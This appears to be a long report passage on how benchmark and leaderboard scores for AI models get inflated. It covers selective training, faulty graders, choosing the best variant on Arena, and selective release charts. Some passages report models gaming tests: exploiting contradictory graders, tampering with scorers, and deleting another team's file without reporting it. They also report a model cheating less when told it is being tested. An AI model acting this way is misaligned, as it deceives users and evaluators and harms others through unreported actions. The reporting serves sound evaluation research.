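| **Mean** | **60%** | **72%** | **68.6%** |

A is last on every dataset. If the leaderboard ranks models by their mean score, A must gain 12 points on average, or 5 × 12 = 60 points in total. In general, the developer sorts the datasets by how much the model could gain on each, G₁ being the largest, and needs the smallest k for which

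G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ number of datasets × gap in the mean

A could gain up to 80 points on arithmetic alone. A perfect arithmetic score would bring its mean to 76% and put it first overall, even though it would still be last in the other four subjects.

A leaderboard can instead use the mean win rate, which counts how many rivals each model beats on each dataset and ignores the margin. B starts with ten wins, two on each of the five datasets, and A starts with none. Each dataset that A trains on gives A two wins and takes one from B. B still leads by seven wins to six after A trains on three datasets, so A has to train on a fourth to take the lead, by eight wins to six.

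Two other rules fall in between. If the leaderboard ranks by median score, A needs three datasets at or above B's median of 74%. If it uses pairwise majority, where the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets, A also needs three.

Gordienko and colleagues made the same calculation for two real leaderboards, one with 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects and the other with 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They treated each model in turn as the one to promote. The table gives the result for the median model, next to the toy example.

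| Ranking rule | Toy example | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 of 5 (20%) | 16 of 57 (28%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median score | 3 of 5 (60%) | 23 of 57 (40%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 3 of 5 (60%) | 29 of 57 (51%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 4 of 5 (80%) | 44.5 of 57 (78%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |

A median model is far from first place, and the labs with the most to gain are already near the top. When the 22 models on the MMLU leaderboard are ranked by mean score, three of them (14%) could be first with training on five subjects or fewer. One of the three is the existing leader, which needs no such training. When the models are ranked by mean win rate, only the leader (5%) qualifies.

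These figures make rigging look easier than it is, because the calculation assumes that the model gets a perfect score on every dataset it trains on and gets no worse at the others. In Singh's experiment, models that had trained on the answers were still far from a perfect score. In the toy example, A would remain behind B if it scored below 80% on arithmetic.

A model's mean win rate can change when someone adds other models to the list, which may explain why more leaderboards don't use it. Stanford originally used mean win rate for its HELM leaderboard but chose mean scores for a new version in 2025, partly for this reason. Artificial Analysis also weights scores. FrontierCode counts for 15% of its index, so ten extra points on FrontierCode would add 1.5 points to a model's total. Release charts often have no overall ranking, so a lab may need to win only the row its customers look at.

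### Practice against a faulty grader

Training on tasks like a benchmark's is most likely to be wasted when the grader is wrong. If an environment's tests accept a partial fix, reinforcement learning rewards the model for stopping there. If they require a function name that the instructions don't mention, it rewards the model for guessing names. When the benchmark has the same faults, the model's score rises but the model is no more useful to the buyer. The faults may well be the same, since a lab can build environments from public code projects, as benchmark makers do.

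SWE-bench Pro shows how common such faults can be. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited those tasks and judged about 30% of them broken. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these inside the project's own code, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. Neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

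Some tests required things that the instructions left out, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests. These faults mainly cause good solutions to fail, which lowers scores until models learn to guess what the tests require. Other tests checked too little, which raises scores directly. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%. The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other.

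In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many passing solutions are incomplete. They collected 4,487 solutions, all written by leading models, that had passed the tests in five coding benchmarks. For each solution, an AI agent listed what the instructions required and wrote new tests for anything the solution seemed to miss. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the model's solution failed it. A second agent then checked that the instructions asked for the tested behaviour.

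By this standard, 34.4% of the passing solutions violated the instructions.

| Benchmark | Original pass rate | Pass rate after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 25.8% |

DeepSWE did badly even though its makers wrote the tests by hand to avoid this problem. One of its tasks is to add a way to assign values to a list in reverse order. A model's solution worked when the new values came from a separate list but failed when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse. The original tests used only separate lists. The model's mistake looks like an ordinary oversight that a busy human programmer could also have made.

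The corrected rates probably underestimate ability, because the audit looked only for bad solutions that had passed, not for good ones that had failed. The audit also depends on an AI agent's reading of sometimes vague instructions. When Yao and colleagues tried to save work by reusing tests across solutions to the same task, the full audit confirmed only about half of the resulting rejections. They attributed this mostly to vague instructions. Even so, the 15-point drop on SWE-bench Pro is large enough that a buyer shouldn't treat a pass on that benchmark as a finished fix.

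Models also sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes an experiment by Zhong and colleagues (2025) in which the tests contradicted themselves, for example by requiring the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Only a model that cheated could pass, so every pass was a case of cheating. GPT-5 passed in 76% of cases, the highest rate of any model in the experiment.

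Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds the figures for the Claude and Grok models.

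| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the standard error for Grok's rate could be as large as 10 points, but that is far too small to explain the gap between Grok and the models at the top. The rates don't measure how much of any benchmark score came from cheating, but they give a buyer a reason to look more closely at the coding scores of the models at the bottom and to expect trouble when those models work unsupervised.

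A model may also behave better when it knows it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a scenario telling the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and tentative, and it used only one scenario. On a wider set of scenarios from the same group, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although Gray Swan found the two models equal. Cheating rates evidently depend heavily on the scenarios, and a low rate is weaker evidence than a high one.

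### Where legitimate training ends

Training aimed at a benchmark can teach a model useful skills, waste money, or do something in between. A useful test is whether the gain carries over to unseen tasks of the same kind, scored by a different grader. Unseen tasks rule out memorised answers, and a different grader rules out tricks that satisfy only the old one.

Suppose a round of training raises a model's benchmark score from 50% to 70%. On new tasks that experienced engineers grade by reading the code, the same training raises its pass rate from 40% to 52%. The model gained 20 points on the benchmark and 12 on the new tasks, so 60% of the benchmark gain carried over. If the new tasks are like the buyer's own, about 12 of the 20 points reflect improved ability and the other 8 are specific to the benchmark.

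Only the lab has the model from before and after the training, but a buyer can apply the same reasoning to one model's lead over another. If model X beats model Y by ten points on the benchmark and by three on new tasks with a different grader, the buyer should plan on a three-point lead.

Most of the available studies changed either the tasks or the grader, but not both. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training for one Python benchmark also improved results on another, but both benchmarks used program tests for grading. Yao and colleagues changed the grader but kept the tasks.

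A lab might train a model on real bug fixes from thousands of software projects, using each project's own tests as the grader. Its only motive may be a better score on SWE-bench Pro, but that makes no difference to a buyer, who needs patches that maintainers would accept in projects outside the training set. If maintainers of those projects accept many more of the model's patches than before, the training was legitimate by this standard. If the model passes more tests but maintainers accept no more of its patches, it has learned to satisfy tests. A mixed result seems most likely, because finding the cause of a bug is a general skill, but passing tests doesn't teach a model to meet requirements like the one the maintainers set in the LOG_WARNING task.

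Now suppose that the lab takes all its practice tasks from the 12 Python projects behind SWE-bench Verified but leaves out the 500 test questions. The model learns where Django keeps its database code and how its maintainers name things and write tests. Much of the gain would probably carry over to new Django bugs, even if maintainers graded the fixes, but probably much less would carry over to a company's private code. The drop in scores on Chen and colleagues' disguised tasks is consistent with this.

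Whether this second model passes therefore depends on what counts as the same kind of task. The training is useful to a team that maintains a Django site, and the score is a fair guide for them, but most of the gain would not carry over to a bank with its own Java system. The lab would do nothing wrong by training on Django, but it would mislead the bank if it presented the score as a measure of software engineering in general. SWE-bench Pro's makers can partly check for this, because their held-out tasks come from different projects than the public ones.

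## Publishing the best of many attempts

A lab can also raise its published score without training for the benchmark, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. Labs usually have several versions anyway, because they try different training data and settings before a release. The size of this selection effect depends on how many versions the lab tests, how much they differ and how noisy the test is.

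### How much the winner gains

Suppose a lab tests N variants of a model on one benchmark. Each variant's measured score is its long-run score on that benchmark plus luck. Let t be the standard deviation of the long-run scores, or how much the variants really differ, and let s be the standard error of each measurement. If both follow a normal distribution, the winner's measured score exceeds the average variant's long-run score by an average of

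gain = c(N) × √(s² + t²)

Here c(N) is the average height, in standard deviations, of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution.

| Variants tested | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(N) | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.0 | 2.25 |

Because c(N) grows slowly, a lab that tests 10 variants already gets about two-thirds of the gain it would get from 50.

Part of the gain is luck and part is a real difference between the variants. On average, each accounts for a share of the gain in proportion to its variance:

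luck = gain × s² / (s² + t²)

If the variants are identical, t is zero and the whole gain is luck. If the test has no noise, s is zero and the lab has found its best variant.

For example, suppose ten variants have true scores that average 75% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each is measured with a standard error of 3 points, which is about right for 200 tasks. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 points. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant would score 75 + 1.54 × 5 = 82.7% on average. Luck accounts for 9/25 of that 7.7-point gain, or 2.8 points. On a fresh set of similar tasks, the same variant would average 79.9%.

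The other 4.9 points are a real gain, but only on tasks like the benchmark's. Some variants may score higher because they suit its format or grader, which won't help a buyer. Suppose the variants' ability on the buyer's own work has a standard deviation of 2 points, and their benchmark-specific gain varies independently with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Together these give the same real spread of 4 points.

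| Part of the score | Standard deviation | Share of variance | Average gain from picking the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability on the buyer's work | 2.0 points | 16% | 1.2 points |
| Benchmark-specific gain | 3.5 points | 48% | 3.7 points |
| Luck | 3.0 points | 36% | 2.8 points |

The published score is 7.7 points higher than the average variant's, but the buyer gets only 1.2 points of that gain. The buyer is still better off with the top-scoring variant than with one picked at random.

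On a fixed benchmark, some of the luck cancels out because all the variants answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every variant's score without helping any of them win, so s should include only the luck that the variants don't share. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated how much luck variants share, using five versions of a small Qwen model and a score that averaged two benchmarks. If the test makers had drawn different questions, the variants' scores would have had a correlation of 0.46, so the luck that can affect which variant wins is √(1 − 0.46), or 73%, of the standard error. If the makers had instead drawn different subjects for one of the two benchmarks, the correlation would have been 0.92, leaving only 28%.

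### How large a lead has to be

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a lab tested, so Yang and Chen calculate how many hidden variants it would take for luck to plausibly explain a published lead.

A model needs a lead of about 1.6 standard errors to pass the usual one-sided 5% test if it is the only attempt, and about 2.9 if it is the best of 27 independent attempts. Because the chance errors in siblings' scores are partly correlated, Yang and Chen find that 27 siblings count as 5 to 19 independent attempts in the cases they consider, so the best one needs a lead of 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors.

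They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models by their average score on six benchmarks. Only three of the 394 leads by one model over the next were large enough to pass the test, even assuming a single attempt. One of those three would fail if the lab had tested as few as three variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. A list of 395 models is bound to have tiny gaps between neighbours, so we can infer little from this about a release chart with four models.

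### Private variants on Arena

The best-documented case of picking a winner comes from Arena. It converts users' votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a 17-point lead to winning 52%.

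*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) audited Arena using records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the project grew out of Cohere's experience of submitting them.

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under made-up names and leaves those tests out of the data it publishes. To count them, researchers collected about 5,900 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had trained it. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. These counts are approximate because a model's answer can be wrong, and 14 models gave no usable answer.

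Meta was about to release Llama 4 at the time. A version of Llama 4 Maverick then entered the leaderboard in second place, but it wasn't the version Meta released to the public. The researchers had no access to the private variants' scores, so they could establish that Meta had 27 variants to choose from, but not how many points it gained by choosing among them.

Singh and colleagues also proved that the expected maximum of several independent scores is always higher than the expected score of one, as long as the scores vary. This holds for any distribution with a finite average, but it doesn't give the size of the gain. To measure that, they submitted their own models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine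 models between them.

Private testing also gives developers data. A company that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt that Arena's users send to that model, so each extra variant brings in more prompts. The audit estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts help predict new ones because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts in a sample from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again, word for word, in January.

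To find out how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
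|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

### Arena's replies

Arena (then called LMArena), which now sells evaluation services to AI companies, disputed most of the paper. The table lists the paper's main claims beside the replies in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

| Claim | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points or more to a score. | The simulation used an arbitrary variance. Testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and fresh votes remove even that. |
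| Identical models received notably different scores. | Their confidence intervals overlap. |
| A few large companies get preferential treatment. | Any provider can test as many variants as Arena has capacity for. |
| Arena had an unstated policy on private testing. | The policy has been public since March 2024. |
| Open models receive a small share of the data. | They receive 40.9%. |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112%. | The experiment used ArenaHard, which has fixed questions and a model judge, not Arena. |

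Arena is right about the simulation. The second version of the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These results are inconsistent, because more variants should add more points. By the formula above, the first result requires scores with a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second requires 27.

The 2025 NeurIPS conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* doesn't settle which figure is correct. Neither appears in its abstract or in the text of the slides that Singh and colleagues presented, although the earlier abstract didn't include a simulated gain either. The conference abstract still reports 27 private variants but attributes them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

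Arena's own estimate of 11 points is easy to check. With 3,000 votes and an even chance of winning each, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. Near an even match, one Arena point corresponds to about 0.144 percentage points of win rate, so s is 0.91 / 0.144, or 6.3 Arena points. For 50 identical variants, the formula gives a gain of 2.25 × 6.3, or about 14 points. Ties would lower the gain, because each counts as half a win and so reduces the variance. If a third of the votes were ties, the gain would be about 12 points.

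So 11 points is a reasonable estimate of the effect of luck alone. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation of identical submissions, in which t is zero, but a company that tests 27 variants before a launch has presumably made them different.

Arena's estimate also depends on the number of votes. The same calculation gives these average gains from luck alone:

| Votes per variant | 10 variants | 27 variants | 50 variants |
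|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 7 points | 8 points |

Even 22 points is a small difference in quality, equal to winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%. But it could move a model several places up a crowded leaderboard, as the 17-point gap between the two identical copies did.

Arena is also right that this 17-point gap is ordinary noise. Each copy's score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so if those are 95% intervals, the gap is 1.1 standard errors. But Singh and colleagues had presented the experiment as a lower bound on what a company can gain from a second submission, and noise makes that gain possible. By publishing only the higher score, Cohere would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two copies without improving the model.

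The 38-point gap between the two different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. If that pair were typical, variants' scores would have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the best of 27 variants would beat the average by 54 points, only about 11 of which would be luck. One pair is far too little evidence for a firm estimate, but it illustrates how real differences between variants could raise the best score by much more than Arena's figure for luck.

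Fresh votes don't remove the real part of the gain, and Arena doesn't think they should. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena said it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people. That is a fair point for a company building a general chatbot, but it is less reassuring for a buyer who wants a model to process insurance claims, because a variant can win votes through a friendlier tone or a more attractive layout.

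The two sides are partly addressing different questions about access. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran Arena at the time, had published rules for testing an unreleased model anonymously, so private testing was no secret. But in its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had left this unclear. Arena also pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Even if every provider could test privately, the policy could still mainly benefit companies that knew about it and had many variants to test.

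The disagreement over data shares is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, which left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's second version gives 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, for a total of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure of 40.9%.

### What training on Arena data can do

The 112% in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in the ArenaHard win rate, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Under Arena's scoring formula, two models with those win rates against the same opponent would be about 205 points apart, several times what luck could add. Human votes might well show a smaller difference than GPT-4o's judgments did, so Arena is right to reject the 112% figure as an estimate of gains on its leaderboard.

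Singh and colleagues defend using ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's rankings. This is weaker support than it looks, because the correlation comes from models that developers had trained in many different ways, and it might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's prompts.

The researchers take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had overfitted to Arena. But MMLU mostly tests exam knowledge, and practice at answering chat prompts is unlikely to teach a model much law or chemistry. The copies trained on Arena data may have become better at conversation in general. To find out, the researchers would have needed new conversations from people who don't use Arena, scored by a different judge. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't show whether the data helps with anything else.

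### Arena's rules today

Private testing is common on Arena. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

Arena changed its rules soon after the dispute. In May, LMArena (2025) published a policy stating explicitly that all providers may test multiple variants. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched to a "preliminary" tag for any model it had tested anonymously before release.

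The tag remains in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, and in a newer version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Under these rules:

- A company can test several variants anonymously, as far as Arena's capacity allows.
- Arena gives the company the results privately, along with conversation data, and the company can withdraw a variant at any time.
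- A variant needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically gets more, before Arena shares its result.
- If the company releases the model, its score is "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes. The policy no longer gives a number.
- A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ.
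- Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles.

How quickly fresh votes remove the effect of luck depends on what Arena does with the old ones, which the policy doesn't specify. Suppose a company tests 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, so that luck adds an average of 13 points to the winner's score. If Arena scores the released model on fresh votes alone, that advantage disappears at once. If it pools old and new votes, 2,000 fresh votes reduce the advantage to about 8 points, and 27,000 reduce it to about 1.

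Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant it tests, with no option to withdraw, and to limit how many variants a company can test. The current rules include neither change. LMArena has defended publishing scores only for released models by saying that people can try those models and verify the results. But it could still publish the number of variants tested, which would let anyone estimate the luck in the winner's score. A buyer who sees a preliminary score can't currently tell how many variants the company tested.

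Cohere suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Going from 27 variants to three would reduce c(N) from 2.0 to 0.85, cutting the gain by more than half. But the limit would have to cover a whole model launch, or a company could still test 27 variants in nine batches of three.

### Repeated tuning against one test set

Arena collects new votes, which can reduce a lucky variant's advantage, but on a fixed benchmark the advantage lasts as long as everyone uses the same questions. The lab can build on it by keeping the variant with the best score, making small changes, testing again and keeping the new winner. After many rounds, the lab has fitted the model to the test set, even though no question entered the training data.

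*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine learning competitions such as those on Kaggle. Participants receive the test questions but not the answers. They can submit predictions as often as the rules allow, and they see a score each time. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

A participant can inflate a score much more by using these scores to combine attempts than by picking the best one. Suppose someone submits 500 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best set will score about 55% by luck. If the participant instead takes the roughly 250 sets that scored above 50% and answers each question by majority vote among them, the result will score about 65%, because each of those sets is slightly more likely than not to be right on any question. The majority vote would still score about 50% on new questions.

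Kaggle's main defence was to limit how often people could submit, and to some extent how precisely it reported scores. It also kept part of the test set back for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt proposed changing what the public leaderboard reveals. Their method, the Ladder, handles each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's score on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
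3. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again.

Suppose the step is one point and the participant's published best is 70%. If a submission scores 70.6%, the published score stays at 70%, and the participant learns only that it wasn't a clear improvement. If a submission scores 71.4%, the published score changes to 71%. With one-point steps, the published score can rise only about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. The person with 500 random sets would see the published score change for only the few that clearly beat the previous best, which is too little information to hold a useful vote.

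The difference grows with the number of submissions, k. The error of Kaggle's leaderboard can grow in proportion to √k, while the Ladder's error, on a test with n questions, is at most on the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3)

Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 but raises the Ladder's bound by only 26%. However, the Ladder's guarantee needs a large test set, because halving the bound takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times as many for an ordinary standard error.

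Blum and Hardt tested Kaggle's method and the Ladder against a deliberate attack. Kaggle's leaderboard quickly became inaccurate as submissions increased, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. They also replayed the submissions from a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. The resulting leaderboard was nearly the same as Kaggle's, because the participants had hardly overfitted. The attack is therefore better read as a worst case than as typical behavior among competitors.

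The Ladder also assumes that each participant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. A company that submits variants under many anonymous names would weaken the Ladder in the same way.

Nobody can apply the Ladder to most AI benchmarks, because a lab that can download a public test can run it thousands of times on its own computers and see the exact score each time. The method could work only for a held-out test whose owner runs the models and controls what the lab sees. Even then, the owner would have to withhold information the lab would want, including its model's results on each question.

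Developers can overfit their own tests too. If someone tries 20 prompts on the same 100 cases and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score will probably drop on new cases. It helps to follow the Ladder's rule and ignore any improvement smaller than the noise. A separate set of cases, used only for a single final check, gives a score that the choice of prompt hasn't inflated.

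## How companies choose what a release chart shows

After a company decides which version of a model to release, it chooses which of the model's scores to publish. Every number on the chart can be accurate even if the company reports selectively, and outsiders rarely see the scores it left out. But they can compare what different companies publish about the same models, and the differences are sometimes large.

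### Which benchmarks appear

Baack and colleagues recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers mentioned when announcing 139 models during 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A buyer comparing two companies' charts will often find few benchmarks in common.

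Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did so. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

More of these benchmarks' authors worked in industry (43.9%) than in academia (39.0%), and the gap was wider for benchmarks published in 2025 (49.3% to 33.0%). In 36 cases, a developer scored its own model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created.

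The study covers announcements but not system cards, so a score missing from an announcement may still be public. It covers only one year, so it can't show whether charts are becoming harder to compare. Its findings about what benchmarks test, but not its counts, depend on categories that one researcher assigned and the other two reviewed. Some of the fragmentation is natural, because the 139 models include image, audio and video generators, and there is little reason to test those on the same benchmarks as a coding model.

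The study also can't show why a developer left a benchmark out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 illustrates how hard that is to judge. Its summary table includes SWE-bench Pro, where Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% and the older Fable 5 scored 80%. It leaves out FrontierCode, where Fable 5.1 scored 1.3 points less than Fable 5. It also leaves out DeepSWE, a set of 113 long coding tasks from the company Datacurve, where Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, 2.5 points below the 69.9% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports for Fable 5. But the table isn't simply a list of wins, because it also omits two coding benchmarks on which Fable 5.1 came first and includes SWE-bench Multimodal, where Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points below Anthropic's own Opus 5.

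OpenAI's tables leave out SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had a good reason, since it had judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. But the omission was also convenient, because Anthropic's table lists OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at only 64.6% on that benchmark.

### Which rivals appear, and whose figures

Leaving one rival out of a chart can change which model comes first. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra leads on DeepSWE with 74.1%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with 73.8%. The table omits Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out the same week with a reported 75.4%. OpenAI could fairly reply that customers couldn't yet use the version of Muse Spark that got this score. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, the score came from a "max" reasoning setting that Meta was holding back for further safety tests.

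A company must also decide where to get its rivals' scores. It can run the rival models itself, copy the figures their makers published or take them from a public leaderboard. Three companies' tables give these scores for the same two models:

| Source of the table | Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | Opus 5 on AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | 26.9% | 19.6% |
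| OpenAI | 70.2% | 26.9% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 68.3% | 50.3% | 46.7% |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen. Anthropic used a version in which some tasks and grading scripts had been corrected, while OpenAI used a subset that works offline, with the official settings. The gap on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, is harder to explain. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) suspects that the benchmark's version, harness, tools, budget or scoring differed.

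Meta gave its rivals much higher scores on AutomationBench than other companies did, so it was evidently not trying to make them look bad. For an earlier Muse Spark model, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* set a rule of using either the rival's published score or Meta's own test result, whichever was more favourable to the rival. But the numbers can still mislead a buyer who combines tables from different companies. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports 49.6% for the new model on AutomationBench, and Anthropic reports 31.4% for Fable 5.1. This 18-point gap is not good evidence that Muse Spark is better, because Meta's table puts Muse Spark slightly behind Opus 5, and Anthropic's table puts Opus 5 behind Fable 5.1.

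Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a published score if the source is clear and the conditions match. The comparison is unfair when a company tests its own new model with the latest harness and the best settings but uses older results, or results at lower effort, for its rivals.

### Harness and computation

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model remembers only what it writes in its notes. The other is an adapter for OpenAI's own interface, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

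| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting changed the score by 45 points on the standard harness and by less than 2 with the adapter. OpenAI's general policy is to publish the highest score across effort levels, which can add a small selection effect.

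OpenAI's table shows 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote discloses that Astra used a different harness but doesn't mention one for the other two models. Astra leads Sol by 92 points in this table. With the standard harness, Astra's lead would be 55 points, assuming Sol's score came from that harness, as seems likely. A developer forum commenter, intenex, quotes an estimate from the scorecard that Sol would reach about 30% with Astra's harness, which would make the lead about 70 points.

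The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the case in its title, because Astra was well ahead on either harness. A developer who builds on OpenAI's interface can use the same features, so 99.9% may be the better guide to the performance they would get. But to compare models, they would need scores for the other two with similar features. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of result.

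A few lines of instructions can also affect a model's score. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it based the message on one in its coding product and didn't optimise it for the benchmark. Anthropic had found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested edits, which FrontierCode penalises, but it published a score from testing without the instruction. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 64.5% to 63.6% on the larger version of the benchmark. Neither company published the size of the instruction's effect, so it isn't clear which model would lead if both had it.

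Limits on how long a model may work can hold back one model more than another. OpenAI tested whether models could exploit recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser, allowing 300 turns per attempt. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which would roughly halve that ratio.

Some companies also report scores from a mode that uses several agents at once. According to *Life After Llama*, Artificial Analysis measured an earlier Muse Spark at 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, while Meta reported 58% in a multi-agent mode. Different testers produced the two figures, so the extra computation may not explain the whole 18-point gap.

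### Attempts, scoring rules, subsets and axes

After running a test, a company can still choose which of several accurate scores to publish. Each row below gives a higher and a lower score for one model on the same benchmark or a subset of it.

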